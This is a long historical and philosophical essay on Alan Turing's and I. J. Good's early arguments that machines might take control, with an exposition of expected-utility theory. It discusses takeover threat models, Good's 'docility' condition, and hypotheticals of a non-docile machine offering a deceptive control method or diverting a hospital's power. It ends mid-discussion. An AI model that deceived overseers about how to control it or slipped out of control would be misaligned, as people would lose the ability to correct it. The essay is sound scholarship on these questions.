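# Turing's and Good's early arguments about machine takeover and the intelligence explosion, and what they assumed about machine goals

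## The two claims and the theory of utility

Alan Turing (1912–1954) and Irving John Good (1916–2009) were British mathematicians who broke codes together in the Second World War. Both later argued, earlier than almost any other scientist, that machines might outgrow human control. Each argument takes up only a few paragraphs. Neither man stated his conclusion in terms of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, but much of the present debate about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence restates their arguments that way, with machines that maximise a "utility function".

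Good had just finished his doctorate at Cambridge when he joined Hut 8, the section of Bletchley Park that attacked German naval ciphers, on 27 May 1941. During Good's first night shift, Turing found him asleep on the floor and refused to speak to him for some days. Good won Turing's respect by solving a problem in the cipher tables, and later noticed that German telegraphists, who had to add dummy letters to their messages, favoured some letters over others. The two worked together for nearly two years. Much of the work was statistical, and Good later credited Turing, alongside Harold Jeffreys, with the Bayes factor, a statistical measure of evidence. After the war both men went to Manchester, where Max Newman headed the mathematics department. Good left in 1948 for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and in 1967 he moved to the United States, where he taught at Virginia Tech.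 Stanley Kubrick consulted him about supercomputers for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Turing made his claim in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c.1951), a talk for the BBC radio programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that machines that could think would soon surpass human beings, and that people should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Good's claim is best known from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any human. Such a machine could design still better machines, he argued, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

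The two claims came after the mathematics of utility theory, as the dates below show, but four decades or more before anyone used that mathematics to argue that AI is dangerous. The later argument, which Bales (2023) examines in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, is that an agent whose choices fit no utility function can be led into sure losses, so an advanced AI will probably come to choose as if it had one. Dates can't show whether the two claims need the theory. An argument needs a theory only if some step in it fails without that theory, and checking for such a step requires knowing what the theory asserts.

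### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Utility, in the sense that matters here, is a number attached to an outcome. John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, asked when such numbers can represent the way somebody chooses among gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to one. A sure outcome counts as a gamble too, with a probability of one. They placed four conditions on the chooser's preferences:

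- Completeness: given any two gambles, the chooser prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: a chooser who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. There is a probability *p* at which the chooser would as soon have B for certain as a gamble yielding A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
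- Independence: a chooser who prefers A to B still prefers A when the same chance of some third outcome C dilutes both options. What C is makes no difference.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions has a utility function. That is, there is a way of giving each outcome A a number u(A) such that the chooser prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. For a gamble that yields A₁ with probability p₁, A₂ with probability p₂ and so on, the expected utility is

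p₁u(A₁) + p₂u(A₂) + …

The converse holds as well: whoever always picks the option with the highest expected utility, for some fixed u, obeys the four conditions.

The proof shows how to find the numbers. The worst outcome gets the value 0 and the best gets 1. For any outcome in between, by continuity, there is a probability *q* at which the chooser is indifferent between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability *q* and the worst otherwise. That *q* is the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace every outcome inside a complicated gamble with its equivalent gamble on best and worst. Each gamble reduces to a single chance of getting the best outcome, and the chooser takes whichever offers the larger chance.

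Suppose Anna can have £40 for certain, or toss a coin for £100 or nothing, which pays £50 on average. She would be indifferent between the sure £40 and a 60 per cent chance of £100. If we set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1, her u(£40) is 0.6. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she takes the £40. Ben would be indifferent at 30 per cent, so his u(£40) is 0.3 and he tosses the coin. Neither is making a mistake, because the theorem doesn't require a particular attitude to risk, and each person's utilities already reflect their own.

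The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. If we multiply all of Anna's utilities by 20 and add 10, the utilities of nothing, £40 and £100 become 10, 22 and 30. The coin toss now scores 20 and the sure £40 scores 22, so Anna still chooses the £40. Any positive multiplier and any added constant would keep her choices the same, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures with different zero points and degree sizes. These changes also preserve the ratios between differences in utility, so the step from nothing to £40 is 60 per cent of the step from nothing to £100 on both scales. The conditions determine nothing more about the utilities, so Anna's 0.6 and Ben's 0.3 do not show that £40 would please her twice as much as him.

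The theorem also places no restriction on what the outcomes are. A miser's preferences can satisfy the four conditions, and so can those of someone who gives everything away. We therefore cannot tell whether a machine is kind, dangerous or interested in people at all just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. Real choosers may not meet the conditions, either. Completeness requires a settled view about every pair of options, and many people violate independence in experiments built on the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles.

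Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximising the expected value of something other than money in 1738. The modern theory, which derives utilities from preferences, begins with a paper the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Von Neumann and Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944 and added the proof of their utility theorem in the 1947 edition. In their version the chooser knows the probabilities. Leonard Savage, an American statistician, showed in 1954 how to derive both the chooser's probabilities and utilities from preferences alone.

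The theorem had been in print, with its proof, for about four years when Turing spoke on the radio, but the dates don't show whether he had it in mind. Good did know the theory. In the 1965 paper, in a passage on how a machine might recognise spoken words, he mentions a "principle of rationality", which is to maximise expected utility, and adds that one must also allow for the cost of handling information. His paragraph on the intelligence explosion, a few pages earlier, doesn't use the principle. Ignorance can't explain the omission, but his argument may still depend on the principle, since people often rely on premises they never state.

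### A function that describes and a function in the machine

The theorem establishes that a utility function exists for a consistent chooser. In this descriptive sense, saying that Anna has a utility function means only that an economist who watched her choose could write the function down and predict her next choice with it. Anna has never seen the number 0.6, and it isn't stored in her brain.

Engineers can also build a machine that stores such a function as part of its mechanism. A delivery robot's program, for example, might hold a table of outcomes with a number beside each. For each route, the robot estimates the probability of each outcome, multiplies it by the outcome's number and adds up the results, then takes the route with the highest total. Someone who dislikes what the robot does can change a number in the table, but Anna has no such table to change. *Intelligence Explosion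 and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the goals of advanced AI, is about the stored kind of function. It discusses a future goal architecture "realized by a utility function" that attaches value to states of affairs. It distinguishes these machines from agents whose only goal is to maximise expected reward, because such an agent might seize control of its own reward signal.

The claim that a machine stores a utility function is a definite one about how it works, and it is false of many machines. The descriptive sense can be so weak that it excludes nothing. For example, the Unix program *cat* prints the contents of a file. If we assign 1 to its printing whatever its code makes it print and 0 to anything else, *cat* maximises utility perfectly, but nobody expects it to resist deletion for that reason. A description of this kind predicts something only if we decide beforehand which outcomes count,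 such as states of the outside world rather than the program's own output, and then find that the machine's choices still fit. An argument from "its behaviour fits a utility function" to "it will fight to protect its goals" needs that restriction as an extra premise.

### Five senses of "goal"

A machine can have a goal in a looser sense even if it falls well short of having a utility function. The possibilities range from no goal, through as-if purpose, trained tendency and stated aim, to a utility function.

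The classic treatment of the lower end is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page paper in which Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow set out to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it. The three looked only at what goes into an object and what comes out, and ignored its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and defined a goal as a final condition in which the object stands in some definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event.

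Rosenblueth and colleagues denied that every machine is purposeful. Clockmakers have a purpose in making a clock, but the clock's movement isn't directed towards any final state. People use guns for definite ends, yet a gun works just as well when fired at random. Neither machine has a goal in any of the senses used here, even when its user does. A target-seeking torpedo does have a goal. It measures how far it is off course and uses the error to correct its path, which engineers call negative feedback. If the correction is too strong, the torpedo overshoots in one direction, then the other, and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this with patients who have a damaged cerebellum and spill a glass of water because the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth. They also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba follows a source without predicting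 where the source will go, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

This is as-if purpose, meaning behaviour that steers towards a result, whatever goes on inside. The definition's weakness is the phrase "may be interpreted". Its inventors admitted that the definition was relatively vague, "and hence operationally largely meaningless", but kept the concept because they found it useful. They also held that the purpose of a person's voluntary act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation, which is hard to reconcile with a method based only on outward behaviour. People generally know what they are trying to do without watching themselves do it, and nothing in the torpedo corresponds to that. The paper drew criticism in the same journal, *Philosophy of Science*, where Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) returned to the subject in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*.

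Philosophers disagree about how much they commit themselves to when they describe a machine as if it had goals. Many start from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of explaining a system by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if the stance is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining an AI system, that is good evidence that the system really is an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) is much more sceptical. It finds problems both with inferring goals from behaviour and with looking for them in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A torpedo that only behaves as if it had a purpose can still sink a ship, so an argument about danger that assumes no more than as-if purpose doesn't have to settle this dispute.

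A trained tendency is a disposition that reward and punishment have produced and that nobody has written down as an objective. Both men had machines with such tendencies in mind. In Turing's scheme, pleasure signals tend to fix a machine's character as it is, and pain signals tend to disrupt it. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He proposed that each connection between neurons have one of a fixed set of strengths. A connection would have a small chance of moving up a step when it helped to activate or inhibit a neuron, and a small chance of moving down a step when it was idle for long enough. One could inspect every connection in such a machine without finding a sentence or table that states its goal.

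*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) cautions that an agent trained on a reward function may not adopt it as its own goal, even though the agent adapts its behaviour to the feedback. A dog that gets biscuits for sitting may come to care about sitting, about biscuits or about the person who gives them, and its behaviour looks the same as long as all three go together. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) raises the same worry about AI systems, since one with the wrong objective may behave helpfully because helpfulness serves that objective. The senses can also overlap, since a trained machine that reliably steers towards some result has as-if purpose too, though its past behaviour may leave open which result that is.

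A stated aim is a goal given to a machine in words. Good gave the clearest example in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), when he said that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Anyone can understand this aim, and it plainly excludes some conduct, but it provides no measure of how well each outcome serves people. Suppose a machine can either restore one patient's sight for certain or take an even chance of restoring the sight of three patients or of none. Both options serve human beings, and the stated aim gives no basis for choosing between them.

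The better choice depends on the utility function. If each patient who regains sight counts as 1, the gamble has the higher expected utility, 1.5 to 1. If curing one patient has a utility of 0.7 and curing three has a utility of 1, because failing everybody seems so much worse than helping only one, the sure cure has the higher expected utility, 0.7 to 0.5. In his lecture, Good doesn't indicate which function he would have chosen, or that he thought the machine would need to be told which to use.

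## Turing's case that machines would take control

Turing predicted a machine takeover in the last paragraph of his talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. In it he questioned the commonplace "You cannot make a machine to think for you", and he spent most of his time on how a machine might learn. He gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a weekly programme from the BBC's Manchester studio in which a panel discussed a guest's talk. Max Newman was a regular panellist.

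The talk survives as a typescript. Turing's mother included it, with some errors, in her 1959 biography of him. The 1996 printing differs in wording from the text in *The Essential Turing* (2004), a collection of Turing's papers edited by the philosopher Jack Copeland. Quotations here are from Copeland's edition.

### The argument in six steps

The last paragraph has fewer than 200 words. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

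1. Engineers can build machines that simulate the behaviour of the human mind very closely and that learn from experience.
2. People will build such machines, in spite of the opposition.
3. Once machine thinking has started, it will not take long to outstrip human powers.
4. The machines will not die.
5. They will be able to converse with each other and so sharpen their wits.
6. Therefore, at some stage, we should expect the machines to take control.

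Turing argued at length only for step 1. The hardest objection he faced came from Gödel's theorem, which implies that a machine that never makes a mathematical mistake must leave some questions unanswered, including some that a mathematician could settle. Turing replied that mathematicians do make mistakes, and that this risk comes with their ability to find entirely new methods. The machine he had in mind would also make mistakes, but it would have to learn from them, since one that kept making the same sort of mistake and couldn't be corrected by argument would soon be recognizable as a machine. The machines that take control in step 6 are therefore fallible.

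Turing asked his listeners to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences of building them. He therefore concluded only that if people build these machines, they should expect to lose control. He expected resistance, some of it religious and some from intellectuals afraid of losing their jobs. He thought the intellectuals were probably wrong to worry, because they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines.

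Step 3 is the boldest premise, and Turing gave no reason for it beyond calling it probable. Some of his other writings support it, and others cast doubt on it. In 1948 he compared nerves with electronic circuits and found that nerves are more compact, use very little energy and don't wear out. The only advantage of circuits was speed, but he thought it was large enough that it might outweigh the rest. In 1947, however, he remarked that no man adds very much to the body of knowledge, and asked why we should expect more of a machine. He also believed that machines would need an education, and he reckoned that a university graduate had had twenty years or more of contact with other people. A machine that needed something similar might not overtake us quickly.

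Steps 4 and 5 help a little here. A scholar's skill is lost when the scholar dies, and each student has to build it up again. A machine that doesn't die keeps what it has learned, and machines that talk to each other can pass it on, so even slow learners might eventually overtake humans. Turing doesn't say that the machines would design better machines, the step on which Good later built his argument. In step 4 he says only that the machines would have no natural lifespan, not that they would want to go on existing.

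Turing's "therefore" needs a further premise, because steps 3 to 5 are about how well the machines would think and step 6 is about who would be in charge. Among people, the cleverest are often not the most powerful. A university, for example, may employ the cleverest people in a country without governing it. Turing comes closest to giving the missing premise at the end of his last sentence, where he says that the machines would take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'".

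### What Butler's *Erewhon* adds

*Erewhon* (1872) is a satirical novel about a traveller who comes upon a country that has given up machinery. As Sci Phi Journal recounts, his watch frightens and angers the inhabitants, who keep a few of their ancestors' watches in museums. To find out why, he reads an old treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which takes up chapters 23 to 25. Turing listed these chapters in the bibliography of his 1950 paper, where he misdated the novel to 1865.

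The treatise, which the online essay *The Book of Machines Chapter 8* reprints, treats machines as close to a new form of life. They change from generation to generation as animals do, but much faster, because people keep building improved models. People also stoke and mend them, and come to rely on them for food and clothing until they could no longer survive without them. By then the machines have gone from servants to masters, although no machine has attacked anybody and nobody could say when the change happened. The Erewhonians found this so convincing that they destroyed their machines. Butler also presents the opposing view, through a second Erewhonian writer who holds that machines are just extra limbs for human beings.

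Butler had tried out the idea in 1863, while farming sheep in New Zealand. In that earlier piece, quoted in Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, he wrote that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat us kindly, since they would depend on us much as we depend on the lower animals. A takeover of this sort needn't involve violence or much unhappiness.

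So *Erewhon* could fill the gap before step 6. People gradually give machines more to do and then can't take it back, so control passes to the machines even if they don't seek anything. But this explanation makes little use of Turing's other premises, since a country could come to depend on steam engines, which are not intelligent, don't converse and wear out. If dependence transfers control, intelligence matters mainly because people will give more work to a machine that does it well. Turing may have had that in mind, but he mentions the novel in a single clause and doesn't say how much of the treatise he accepts.

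### The power switch, the pig and the rat

Turing's other broadcast on the subject that year, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), aired on the BBC Third Programme on 15 May. According to his mother, he didn't listen to it then but found the courage to hear the repeat in July.

In this talk, Turing gave a different argument for step 1. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any other calculating machine. If the brain is a machine whose behaviour can in principle be calculated, then a computer with enough storage and speed can imitate it. Turing thought this might take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and he admitted that nobody knew how to write the program. He compared the task to writing a book about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to write.

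Near the end, Turing turned to what he called the irrational arguments, meaning people's dislike of the idea. A machine that can think, he said, might think more intelligently than we do, and he asked where that would leave us. Even if people could hold the machines "in a subservient position", say by cutting their power when it mattered, he thought the human species would still feel "greatly humbled". He saw the same danger and humiliation in the theoretical possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us, but said we have lived with them for so long, without their getting much cleverer, that we no longer worry about it. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come "within the next millennium".

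Control here means the ability to cut off the power. With "even if", Turing allows that humans might keep this ability after the machines had become more intelligent. That is hard to reconcile with the "therefore" of *A Heretical Theory*, because if people can stay in charge of machines that outthink them, superior intelligence isn't enough for a takeover. The two talks are consistent only if humans eventually lose the ability to turn the machines off. Turing didn't make the connection himself, but Butler's treatise suggests one way this could happen, since people who depend on a machine for their food can't turn it off without going hungry.

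The power switch is also the only safeguard in either talk that implies the machines might need holding back. Turing must have imagined that machines not kept in a subservient position would do something people would want to stop, but he gave no hint of what it was. He talked about wounded pride instead. His comparison with animals has the same emphasis, because he says we would be humbled by being overtaken in intelligence.

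Turing's two timescales are consistent because they cover different intervals. In the May broadcast, he gave a thousand years from 1951 as the outer limit for the arrival of machines more intelligent than we are. In *A Heretical Theory*, "not long" is the time between the start of machine thinking and the point at which machines surpass us. He also gave rough dates for the start itself. He told his May audience that by the end of the century it would probably be possible to program a machine whose typed answers were extremely hard to tell from a man's. In a BBC discussion in January 1952, he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance of passing as human with no questions barred.

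In the May talk, Turing also discussed Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that the mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed could do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Turing agreed that a machine can only do what we order it to do, but he denied that we must know what our orders will lead to. A gardener who plants a seed gets a plant without understanding germination, and a programmer may likewise give a machine instructions whose results surprise him. Turing thought we should be pleased when this happens, as a teacher is pleased with an inventive pupil. It follows that people can give a machine all its orders without knowing what it will do, which is much weaker control than most people would suppose they had.

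### Earlier versions, 1947 to 1950

Turing had been making related claims for four years, starting with a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947. The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, or ACE, a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He divided the people who would work with it into masters and servants. The masters would write its programs, which he called instruction tables, and the servants would feed it punched cards, repair it and collect the data it needed. In time, he said, "the calculator itself will take over the functions both of masters and of servants".

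Turing expected mechanical and electrical limbs and sense organs to replace the servants. For example, a device that could follow a curve would do the work of the girls who read values off graphs and punched them on cards. The masters would be replaced too, because as soon as any technique becomes routine, somebody can write an instruction table that lets the machine carry it out. In this account, the calculator "takes over" by doing jobs that people have arranged for it to do, without any struggle for power.

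The "very real danger" Turing mentioned in this lecture was that the masters might refuse to let the machine take their jobs. They would then surround their work with mystery and make excuses in "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion.

*Intelligent Machinery*, a report Turing wrote for the laboratory in 1948, first appeared in print in 1968, after his death. It opens with reasons why people assume that machines can't be intelligent. One is an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have rivals in intellectual power. Turing thought this was at least as common among intellectuals, who have more to lose. He compared it with our feelings about being superseded by another animal species, as he later did with the pig and the rat. Another reason is the religious belief that trying to build such machines is "a sort of Promethean irreverence". He called both objections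 purely emotional and saw no real need to refute them, but he added that anyone who felt their force was bound to be left "rather uneasy about the whole project".

The report also describes a physical danger. Turing considered building a mechanical man with television cameras, microphones, wheels and an electronic brain. It would have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself, and Turing wrote that "the danger to the ordinary citizen would be serious". He dropped the plan as too slow and impracticable, and instead proposed a machine more or less without a body, which could play games, learn languages, break codes and do mathematics.

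That choice affects what control could mean for the machine in *A Heretical Theory*, which has no hands or feet and communicates through a typewriter. In the 1948 report, Turing used the word "controlling" for machinery that deals only with information, and "active" for machinery that produces a definite physical effect, such as a bulldozer. The ACE was a controlling machine, and a brain probably was too. A machine that only types can run human affairs only if people first act on what it types or connect it to the limbs Turing had described in 1947.

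"Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (Turing, 1950), the last of the earlier texts, proposed Turing's test for machine thinking. In it he answered an objection he called "heads in the sand": "The consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful." Its supporters therefore hope and believe that machines can't think. According to the blog summary *Alan Turing's Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (2011), Turing refused to consider so trivial an argument. He did explain that it appeals to people because they like to believe humans are necessarily superior to the rest of creation, and so in no danger of losing their "commanding position". He offered people who felt this way consolation rather than a refutation. He was surely right that a dreadful consequence is no evidence that something is impossible, but his reply doesn't address whether the consequences of machines thinking would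 be dreadful.

In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) reads Turing as a satirist and finds the same argument in his writings every year from 1947 to 1951. Turing repeatedly raises the prospect of machines as intellectual rivals and scorns the people who would resent them, but he much more rarely infers that machines would take control. He says outright that we should expect this only in *A Heretical Theory*. The 1947 lecture describes machines taking over jobs, and the 1950 paper describes people anxious about losing their commanding position.

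### How Turing's machine chooses

Just before the takeover paragraph, Turing described how his learning machine might decide what to do. It would keep a chronological list of everything said to it, everything it had said, and every move and card it had played. It would also have what he called indexes of experiences. One might list words alphabetically with the times they had appeared, and another might hold patterns of stones on parts of a Go board. Later, the memory might include parts of the machine's own past states, so that "it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been".

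When the machine has to make a choice, it looks up features of the present situation in its indexes to find what it did in similar situations and whether the outcome was "good or bad", and it chooses accordingly. Turing suggested that when the evidence conflicts, as it often will, a crude rule would do at first, such as taking whichever action "has the greatest number of votes in its favour". He pointed out that engineers sometimes solve problems with very rough rules, by checking only whether one quantity rises or falls with another.

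To make the outcomes in the machine's record good or bad, Turing proposed giving its teacher, whom he called the schoolmaster, two keys that represent pleasure and pain. The machine would learn to treat conditions that had constantly accompanied pleasure as desirable in themselves, and those that had accompanied pain as undesirable. It might come to recognise signs of the schoolmaster's anger as so ominous that he would no longer need to "apply the cane".

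This goes beyond Turing's 1948 scheme, in which pleasure and pain directly fixed or unsettled the machine's character. The 1951 machine consults a record of past outcomes, which brings it closer to weighing its options. It still doesn't maximise expected utility, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose such a machine advises a ferry captain who can reach harbour by a short channel or a long one. Its index holds ten earlier crossings by each channel in similar weather. By the short channel, the ferry arrived on time nine times and ran aground once. By the long channel, it arrived on time seven times and half an hour late three times. The schoolmaster pressed the pleasure key after every punctual arrival and the pain key after everything else. The machine recommends the short channel because it has nine good outcomes to the long channel's seven. Subtracting the bad outcomes doesn't change the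 recommendation, because the short channel still wins by eight to four.

To compare expected utilities, we need a number for each outcome. Let a punctual arrival count as 1, a late one as 0 and running aground as −50, and let the past frequencies serve as probabilities. Then the two channels score

short: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−50) = −4.1

long: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

and the captain should take the long one. The vote goes wrong because the keys record only that an outcome was bad, and a wreck counts for no more than a delay. If we gave every good outcome 1 and every bad outcome 0, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.7, and expected utility would agree with the vote.

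The vote also favours actions with a longer history, whatever numbers are chosen. Suppose that the ferry has used the short channel 50 times, with 30 punctual arrivals, and the long channel 10 times, all of them punctual. The vote favours the short channel by 30 to 10, but any utility function that ranks punctual arrivals above the others would favour the long channel. The machine could therefore keep repeating an action merely because it has often taken it before.

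Turing didn't expect the crude rule to last. He thought that very late in its education the machine would probably have investigated the whole question itself, "by means of some kind of index", and might have arrived at a highly sophisticated rule which, "one hopes", would also be highly satisfactory. He didn't say whom the rule would satisfy or what it would be, so it might or might not be to maximise expected utility. Presumably the machine would compare rules by how well things had gone when it followed them, and by then it would count as good all the conditions that had become desirable by association. The schoolmaster need not have chosen any of these deliberately. For example, if he always smoked a pipe while he pressed the pleasure key, the machine might have come to count pipe smoke as a good outcome.

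### The gap before the conclusion

The takeover argument doesn't depend on any of this machinery. Step 1 requires machines that learn, and the two keys are one way to teach them. A different teaching method would leave steps 2 to 6 unchanged. In his final paragraph, Turing doesn't mention pleasure, pain or votes. He also doesn't say which conditions the machines would find desirable by the time they outstripped us, or whether power over human beings would help bring those conditions about. A machine that had learned to value winning at Go, for example, might not seek power over people.

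He also does not explain how people would lose control, even though his scheme gives them a good deal of it. The schoolmaster operates the keys and chooses the lessons. A mechanic may return the machine to an earlier state if he suspects that it has gone wrong. Turing also wanted each machine to use a tape of random noughts and ones in its choices, and he noticed that an experimenter could steer its development by faking the tape. If the experimenter dictated ten two-way choices, a machine with a truly random tape would have only a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of making the same ten. A complete argument for step 6 would have to explain why all these powers eventually fail, or why people stop using them.

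Turing's choice rule makes a sudden bid for power less likely than a gradual takeover. In its crude form, the rule compares actions by their results in similar past situations, and a sudden bid for power would have no past results to count as votes in its favour. But suppose that the machine once decided a minor question on its own, perhaps because the random tape tipped the balance, and the schoolmaster, glad to be spared the work, pressed the pleasure key. That decision now has a vote in its favour, so the machine is more likely to decide the next similar question alone. Many such steps could give the machine a great deal of control without anyone, including the machine, having aimed at that result. Once the machine has revised its rule, this reason for thinking a sudden bid less likely no longer holds, because Turing leaves open what the new rule would allow.

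## Good's intelligence explosion and the docility condition

Turing's machines surpass people by learning and by talking to each other. Good saw a faster route, because a machine skilled at intellectual work can work on designing machines. He published versions of this argument over more than a decade, and his remarks about the machine's goals change from version to version.

### Four versions, 1951 to 1965

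Good traced the idea back to 1951, the year of Turing's broadcasts. In a note to his 1962 essay, at the words "explosive development in science", he refers the reader to page 107 of volume 114 of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, series A. The note shows that he thought he had said something similar there, but not whether he already had machines designing machines in mind.

Good certainly had the idea of an intelligence explosion by 17 December 1958, when he gave a lecture that IBM published the following June. Most of the lecture is about perceptrons, machines made of artificial neurons, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt hoped could sort shapes without a programmed definition of each one. Near the end, Good supposed that somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million. People could then use it to design a better one, and at this point "an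 'explosion' will clearly occur". Machines would take on all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work.

Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. The guess assumed that people would build one within a century, which he considered more likely than not. He also suspected that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was close to a "critical size", so the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

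Good's next version, "The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence," appeared in *The Scientist Speculates* (1962), an anthology he edited. It started with a much less intelligent machine, one with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution had taken billions of years to produce a human baby, but only a million of those years were in human form, so Good thought that building the lizard-level machine was perhaps the main problem. At many times the expense, engineers could probably then build the equivalent of a baby, and for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that "explosive" development, meaning far faster than any science had developed before, would happen in 1978.

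Good thought machines more likely than not had no ceiling, but he admitted that they might reach one and be no more than "fantastically useful" for looking things up, translating and writing uninspired music. The main hope for an intelligence explosion would then be specially bred human geniuses.

### The inference of 1965

The 1965 paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, a view Good later gave up. Its argument for the explosion takes up one short paragraph:

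1. An ultraintelligent machine can, by definition, far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. Therefore the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

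Steps 1 and 2 strictly imply only that the machine would be a far better designer than any person. It might still fail to design anything better than itself if each improvement is harder to find than the last. Step 4 also moves from what the machine could do to what would happen. In the two earlier versions, people get the machine to act by putting it to work or asking it for a design. In 1965 Good doesn't say who sets it to work.

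Good spent more effort on an economic objection. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good replied that highly intelligent people can overlook the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine with only ordinary intellectual ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the cost, though he gave no reason for that figure.

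### What the docility condition asks

Without its proviso, step 5 reads as a promise that the machine will do all further inventing for us. The proviso makes this conditional on the machine telling people how to control it. If it doesn't, they need to make at least one more invention, a means of control, without help from a machine that is more intelligent than they are.

Taken literally, the condition requires only that the machine tell people a method of control that works. It needn't like them, share their aims or obey their other orders, and they must apply the method themselves. A machine might answer every question honestly but repeatedly divert a hospital's electricity to its own work on prime numbers. It would still be docile enough if it told the operators how to stop the diversion when they asked. The word "keep" in Good's condition suggests that the operators already have some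 control when they ask, so the condition is about retaining control rather than regaining it.

The machine must also know how people can control it. Its intelligence helps here, because finding ways to control machines is an intellectual activity, and by definition the machine does it far better than people. But people would find its answer hard to judge, because a machine that isn't docile could describe a method that looks just as good. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, people can check the proposed factors of a number by multiplying them. A method of control is harder to check, because it has to work when the machine has most reason to resist it, and people may not get a second try. Good had remarked in a note to the 1962 essay that we tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers don't fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected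 training by reinforcement to produce such judgements, which would make it hard for the designers to tell whether the machine was docile.

"Docile" comes from a Latin word meaning easily taught. That fits the machine in the 1965 paper, which needs ordinary language so that its instructor can teach it rapidly and later learn rapidly from it. But the docility condition matters only at that later stage, when the machine has to teach people how to control it. Good doesn't describe any lesson that would make the machine willing to do so.

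He also leaves it unclear how far the condition extends. The "it" to be kept under control is the first ultraintelligent machine, but after the explosion its successors do the inventing. Good says that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, and he declined to guess on what principles. For people to need no further invention, the first machine's method of control must also work on the later ones, or each of them must be docile too. The second possibility is precarious, because if every generation has a 99 per cent chance of being as docile as the one before, the chance that docility survives 50 generations is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

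### What Good's machines aim at

Good's condition specifies what the machine must do, but not what would lead it to do so. He discusses aims and motives in scattered remarks across the lecture, the essay and the paper, using several of the senses of "goal" set out earlier.

Good's definition of learning in the lecture presupposes an aim. An organisation with an aim and a procedure for trying to achieve it learns if it uses experience to modify the procedure in a way that tends to improve it. It can also learn at a higher level, which he called type II, by improving its method of modifying the procedure. A chess player whose aim is to win learns when she drops a bad opening, and does type II learning when she finds a better way to study openings. As-if purpose is enough for this definition, which requires only some result by which to judge one procedure better than another. The aim itself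 stays the same at every level. If the player came to care more about elegant games than about winning, that change would not count as learning, even though experience had produced it.

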